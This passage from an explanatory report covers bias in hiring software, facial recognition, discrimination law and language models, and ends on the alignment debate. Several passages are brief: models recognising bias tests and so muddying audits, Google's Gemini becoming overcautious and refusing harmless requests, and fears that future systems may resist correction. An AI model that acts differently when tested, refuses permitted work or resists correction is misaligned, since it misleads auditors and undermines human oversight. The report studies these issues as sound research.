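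The data have gaps that significance tests cannot fix. About 60% of applicants did not report their race. The researchers had to leave out both people and positions as a result, so they expect that they undercounted adverse impact. The rates could also be too high or too low if people who withhold their race score differently from those who report it. The records end in 2022 and cover games, not résumé screening or language models. Most importantly, the researchers had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so they could not test whether the scores predict good work (their *validity*).

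### Rejection by every employer

An audit of one employer cannot show what happens when a person applies elsewhere and is screened by the same vendor's software. Among pymetrics applicants, 10% of those who applied for four positions were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied for ten. If each decision were independent and had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people applying for four positions would be rejected for all four. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and also found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce.

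Some of the overlap results from how the system works. Employers shared 42 of the models, and pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor session could count against an applicant many times. The researchers also examined an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. The number of applicants rejected everywhere in that experiment matched what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is suggestive but not decisive, because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and counted calls from employers instead of software recommendations.

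Better or different applications would have helped many of these people. When pymetrics ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But nobody applies to 495 jobs. In a simulation with a more realistic range of jobs, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The study had no measure of ability, so it is unknown how many of the people rejected everywhere would have been good at the work. The results still show that a vendor's mistake about a person can affect that person's applications to more than one employer.

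### Testing again after a change

The best-known evidence that audits change products comes from face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classified a person's sex from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and compared error rates for each combination of sex and skin tone. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

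Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies that the first audit had not named.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

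The three companies named in the first audit all improved, while the two companies added in the second had error rates close to those the first audit had found. Public pressure is the most likely explanation. However, the second audit used the same photographs, so part of the improvement may have come from companies tuning their systems to a test they already knew.

Police software tries to recognise who someone is, which is a different task from guessing their sex. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 recognition algorithms on 18 million photographs of 8 million people. False matches, in which the software mistakes two people for one, were often 10 to 100 times more common in some groups than in others. They were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China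 did not have high false-match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data mattered. Missed matches varied much less between groups.

NIST now tests new facial recognition algorithms continuously and publishes each one's false match rates by sex, age and region of birth. These rates vary widely between products, so a police force needs the figures for the version it has bought, at the threshold it uses. When set to a low threshold in British tests published in December 2025, the software that police used to search a national database wrongly returned a candidate in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%.

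### From a false match to an arrest

If police compare a picture from a shop camera with 10 million photographs, and the software wrongly matches one pair in a million, the search will return about 10 strangers. If the false match rate is ten times higher, it will return about 100. Many systems list the closest faces however weak the resemblance, so even when the culprit is not in the database, the search can return candidates, all of them innocent.

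An officer then picks a candidate and may show the photograph to a witness. If the witness identifies the candidate, this is not independent evidence, because the software chose the candidate for looking like the culprit. Wrongful arrests tend to happen when nobody checks for evidence that could expose the mistake, such as an alibi, a phone record or a fingerprint.

Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested in Kentucky in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud after a facial recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to the complaint described in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), his local police force's policy allowed officers to use matches only as investigative leads. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective continue, ruling that the Constitution forbids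 an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

In another case, US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 after a false facial recognition match. She spent six months in jail and is now suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*). Her complaint alleges that police treated the match alone as sufficient grounds for arrest (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

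CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. Most of the early known cases involved Black people. The count includes only cases that became public, and nobody publishes the total number of searches, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. Better software would reduce false matches, but requiring independent evidence before an arrest would protect people from those that remain.

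### Disparate impact in US law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids both disparate treatment and disparate impact in employment. In a disparate-impact case, the applicant must first show that a specific practice causes a significant gap between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's purpose and does less harm to the disadvantaged group. The pymetrics study provides evidence only for the applicant's first step. It does not show whether the games were job-related or whether a less harmful model existed.

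Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, thinks this old test works well for new software. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. The test does not require proof that a developer meant to discriminate.

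The federal government now rejects much of this approach. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make race-based decisions (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). In its view, courts should presume that selection methods are job-related, and only practices with no plausible relation to the job can create liability. Applicants would also need stronger proof of causation and would have to identify an alternative that works equally well. Almost any commercial hiring tool could pass this test without evidence that its scores predict performance.

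Burrows and other former EEOC officials replied on 1 July, and Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises their case. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has covered practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities, whatever the motive, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. They also object that it offers no evidence that employers feel pressure to hire by race. The critics describe current law more accurately, because Congress wrote the employer's burden of justification into Title VII in 1991, but the Supreme Court could still accept the constitutional argument.

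Federal agencies normally follow the office's opinions, but courts do not have to. The opinion does not amend Title VII or override Supreme Court decisions, and private applicants and state agencies can still sue. An employer that stops auditing because federal enforcement has weakened therefore risks being sued.

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other agencies adopted in 1978. OPM, the federal personnel office, has removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but had announced no final rescission by early December 2026. Yet in June the White House had extended approval for the record-keeping they require until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026).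 Rescission would remove the rule of thumb, but a significant gap in selection rates could still serve as evidence under Title VII.

The federal government may also collect less employment data. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to end the yearly reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category, as Greene (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. The change still needed public comment and final approval. These reports help regulators decide where to investigate, but they cannot replace an audit of a hiring tool because they cover employees rather than applicants.

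### Mobley v. Workday

The main American test of a vendor's liability is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to manage job applications. Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening features and been rejected every time. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim as a collective.

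Among other attempts to narrow the case, Workday argued that federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, a position two federal appeals courts have taken, as HR Dive reported. The age claim is still before the court. In June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law continue because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

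In two filings on 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse wider classes that could include millions of applicants (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the hiring decisions. It also says that two companies built the three features in dispute, that the features were trained on different data, and that each customer chooses whether and how to use them. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

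Workday's argument raises the same difficulty as the pymetrics data. If the features work differently for each customer, a single impact ratio across all customers could hide discrimination at some employers or wrongly implicate others. But if each applicant has to sue alone, few will have data on enough decisions to compute a ratio.

### State and city rules

Colorado has scaled back the broadest state law on the subject. Its 2024 act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and required users to run risk-management programmes and impact assessments. SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027, replaces those duties with disclosure. People must receive notice when automated technology plays a material part in an important decision about them. After an unfavourable decision, they can get an explanation, correct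 wrong data and ask for human review. These rights help a person who suspects an error, but an individual explanation cannot reveal a gap between groups. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, as Mills reports.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit of automated hiring tools, and employers must publish the impact ratios each year. Bommasani and colleagues object that the city's instructions appear to let a vendor merge data from many employers, which is how the pymetrics disparities disappeared, and that employers have discretion to decide that the law does not cover them. A useful rule would require results for each position and give employers less discretion over whether it applies to them.

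### European law

EU discrimination law has a counterpart to disparate impact called *indirect discrimination*. Whoever applies a rule that has this effect can justify it by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. EU law has no general four-fifths threshold, so judges decide case by case how large the disadvantage must be. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to disprove it.

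EU law may also make it harder for vendors to deny responsibility for decisions based on their software, as Workday is trying to do in California. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision under data protection law if a lender relies heavily on it.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. Developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing, must examine their data for biases likely to cause discrimination and take steps to prevent and correct them. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, which addresses the missing information that limited the pymetrics study. They must also guard against feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release.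 The Act bars police from making a decision that harms someone legally based only on a match from a facial recognition search of recorded images.

These duties are not yet in force. An amendment of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Older texts, including the pymetrics study, give the earlier date of August 2026. The Act does not specify which error rates should be equal or how large a gap is acceptable, so developers will still have to choose a fairness criterion and defend it.

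## Bias in language models and its relation to AI alignment

The systems in the previous sections mostly produce scores or yes-or-no decisions, so an auditor can count their errors. Language models learn associations between words, which can affect any task they perform. Researchers first measured these associations in word embeddings, which came before today's models.

### Word embeddings

An embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that software learns from the words appearing near that word in a large body of text. Words with similar uses get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

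Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used this to build the Word Embedding Association Test. For a word w and two sets of attribute words A and B, such as male and female terms, the test computes:

s(w, A, B) = (average cosine of w with words in A) − (average cosine of w with words in B)

If "engineer" has an average similarity of 0.35 to male terms and 0.25 to female terms, its score is 0.10. If "nurse" has 0.20 and 0.38, its score is −0.18. The researcher adds up the scores for one set of target words, such as technical jobs, and subtracts the total for another set of the same size, such as caring jobs. The researcher then shuffles the words between the two sets many times to see how often chance alone would produce so large a difference.

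An embedding trained on web text reproduced many biases that psychologists had found in people, from a preference for flowers over insects to racial and gender stereotypes. Some of the associations matched facts, such as the share of women in different occupations. The test used to find these biases therefore measures association, and someone must still judge whether an association is unfair in a particular use.

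In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a way to reduce gender bias in word vectors. They used pairs such as "he" and "she" to find a gender direction, then removed the component along it from the vector of every word that should be gender-neutral. If g is the gender direction scaled to length 1, a word's vector v becomes v − (v·g)g, which has no component along g.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender bias in word vectors could still be recovered after debiasing. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors and had a clustering algorithm sort their debiased vectors into two groups without gender information. The groups matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words also predicted the gender association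 of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "teacher". A résumé classifier could learn from those patterns even if it never saw a gendered word.

### Dialect prejudice

Language models can also give acceptable answers about a group while treating its members worse. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested this with African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. They adapted the *matched guise* technique, in which listeners judge recordings of the same message in two dialects. The researchers gave models 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into Standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation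 began "I am so happy". They then compared the probabilities the models gave to adjectives describing the speaker. They also tested unmatched tweets, because topics differ between dialects too.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its top adjectives included "intelligent" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". Across the 12 models tested, speakers of the dialect were matched with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet, the models preferred conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. For hypothetical murderers, they preferred a death sentence in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. These figures show an association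 between dialect and the models' judgments, but they do not show what a model would recommend if given a real case file.

Newer models still show prejudice against African American English. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, with both names and dialect. All 19 were more likely to call a person hireable if the text used a Black name instead of a white one, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. But all 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable if the same introduction was in African American English, by an average of 30.5 points. They also rated the dialect as less professional, by 77.4 points. That rating partly reflects conventions about formal writing, so the hireability gap is better evidence of prejudice. The dialect results come from only 35 pairs of texts, which Törnberg constructed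 from a list of dialect features.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between the dialects' ratings was larger when a model saw both versions of a tweet together, as it might when ranking candidates, and larger still when the prompt named the dialects. By contrast, Hofmann and colleagues had found that models answered more favourably when the prompt named African Americans, so post-training may affect answers about a race without affecting answers about its dialect.

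The problem also extends beyond the United States. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested ten models with publicly available weights on 260 sentences in four varieties of English. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with worse adjectives than Standard American English for tenants, neighbours and roommates. The models favoured Nigerian Standard English for tenants but penalised it more as the relationship became closer. This suggests that a dialect's prestige matters as well as its speakers' race. However, the Nigerian sentences were written by a language model and checked by only two native speakers.

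### Correspondence audits

Audits that change only a name give a more favourable picture of recent models, and some contradict earlier findings. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level job advertisements. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black or white, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

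GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap found in a field experiment with large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women. The change over time is less certain than the individual results because the audit included only one model from before 2024.

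*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports the results of 40,726 requests to five newer models about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. The models rated people individually, made yes-or-no decisions about them, or ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the data rule out a ranking penalty larger than about 0.05 places. The ranking results for lending and emergency care are less precise, so a larger penalty is possible there.

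The models usually recognised an undisguised bias test. They were given four copies of one application under names from four racial groups and asked to rank them. When later asked what the request was for, they volunteered that it was a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They ranked all four candidates equal every time, but they did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence that they were hiding a racial preference. Because the instructions allowed ties and the applications were otherwise identical, the equal rankings also don't show whether the models have racial preferences.

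Vohra and Ravikiran disguised their fairness test by varying the quality of the applications. They rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. The models then mentioned, unprompted, that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time. In these rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference could be due to chance. An employer can reduce the effect of list order by having the model rank the same candidates several times, listed in a different order each time.

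A test that uses only names misses any bias that other cues trigger. Törnberg found that the same 19 models favoured Black names in hiring but penalised a Black dialect. Names also carry information about class, and a model may not associate every name with the group the auditor intended.

Pain management is another test for bias in language models, because American doctors have historically given Black patients less pain treatment than white patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations, with race and sex either stated or suggested by a name. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction, and estimates of pain severity differed by less than one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results are weaker evidence of equal treatment,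 because the smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same white male reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

Some recent audits still find large biases. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six models small enough to run on an ordinary computer, varying the wording of the job advertisement. Words such as "competitive" lowered women's scores, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered those of non-white candidates. The profiles stated each candidate's sex or race, and removing these labels showed that they were the main cause of the bias. The results may not apply to larger models or to applications that only hint at a person's group, but they show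 that an audit using one neutral advertisement can miss bias that different wording would trigger.

### Post-training, prompts and overcorrection

Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training explains why newer models no longer favour white names. Törnberg suggests that post-training would affect names more than dialect because developers can easily notice and correct a lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily", while a penalty for dialect is harder to spot. This fits the results, but neither audit compared the same model before and after post-training. Model size and training data may also have contributed. The smaller of the two Llama models that Gao and colleagues tested had the strongest preference for Black names, while the larger had no significant racial preference.

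Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives the models associated with African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of African American English, the average rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. Other differences between the two models may have contributed to the improvement.

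Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned a single model to give each tweet in African American English the score it had originally given the Standard American English version. This reduced the gap between the dialects for some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but not consistently when it compared them side by side. Prompting the model to avoid bias helped in most cases, but the results varied between runs.

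Correcting for bias can cause other errors, as happened with Google's Gemini in February 2024. Users who asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 received images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and requests for America's founding fathers produced similar mistakes. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior executive, said the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. The faulty pictures are well documented, but Google did not publish a test that separated the effect of training from that of any instructions the product added to users' prompts.

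### Bias as a specification problem

*AI alignment* is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One of its central problems is misspecified objectives, which reward something other than the intended goal. A biased proxy can be a misspecified objective.

The developers of the hospital programme in the first section wanted to find the sickest patients but trained the software to predict spending. Predicting spending more accurately would not have removed the bias, because the objective was wrong. Alignment researchers worry about the same pattern in more capable systems, which may become better at pursuing the wrong goal.

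The comparison also applies to attempts to remove bias. The debiasing method that Gonen and Goldberg tested reduced a measure of gender bias to zero but left most of the bias in place. Post-training that improves a model's answers about race but leaves its judgements of dialect unchanged would be a similar failure. In both cases, developers improve a visible measure without removing the bias it is meant to represent.

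The comparison is less useful when people disagree about the objective. Almost everyone involved in the hospital programme could agree that it should help the sickest patients, but in the COMPAS dispute each side had a different, reasonable standard of fairness, and no imperfect score could meet both when base rates differed. Gemini's developers faced a similar choice over whether pictures of "a doctor" should reflect the doctors working today, the wider population or a future profession with equal opportunities. Better engineering cannot settle which of these is right, although it can implement any of them.

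Many biased systems do not have a misspecified objective. The speech recognisers in the first section had an appropriate objective but were probably trained on too few recordings of Black speakers. In the Dutch benefits scandal, much of the harm came from what officials did after the model had selected a family. A lender may also get the profits it wants from a system that applicants consider unjust. Some alignment researchers fear that future systems will resist correction, whereas the hospital's software could not stop its developers from changing its target. Work on biased proxies is relevant to alignment but covers only part of the problem.

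### The dispute over priorities

Researchers who study present harms and those who study catastrophic risks have often disagreed about which deserves more attention. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) made an influential case for focusing on present harms. It argued that larger collections of web text do not guarantee a wider range of views, because internet access is unequal and the methods of collecting and filtering text favour dominant groups. It also warned about energy use and datasets too large to document, and recommended that developers budget for choosing and documenting data before training a model.

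Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company in December 2020 after a conflict over the paper. She says Google fired her. Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots* reports that this happened after she refused to take her name off the paper. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper had arrived too late for proper review and ignored relevant research. He said Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told the reviewers' names, and that Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru replied that she had offered to discuss a leaving date but had not resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit that studies the harms of AI and alternative ways to develop it.

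The dispute became more public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, but the paper's four listed authors objected. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business (*Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argued that present harms follow from the actions of people and companies, and that regulation should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing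 their research*) that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

People who work on catastrophic risk argue that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday", makes this argument. If people might permanently lose control of an AI system, they also need to start work on prevention before the harm occurs. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics reply that estimates of such risks are speculative, while biased systems are already harming people.

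Work on bias and work on future risks from AI do not have to compete. An AI policy group at the Institute for Advanced Study, quoted by VentureBeat, said that both present harms and uncertain future risks need urgent attention. The two kinds of work also share some problems. For example, test results can be harder to interpret if a model detects that it is being tested, whether the test is for discrimination or dangerous behaviour. But money, skilled staff and legislators' time are limited, so setting priorities still matters.

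*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested one part of the critics' argument. In three survey experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or read no headlines. Headlines about catastrophic risks strengthened belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and job losses. In the third study, participants in every group considered these harms more likely than a catastrophe.

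In the second study, however, catastrophic headlines lowered participants' ratings of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction. The third study did not reproduce this effect. The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines do not make the public stop caring about present harms. They did not test whether years of debate about extinction change what governments regulate or which research receives funding.
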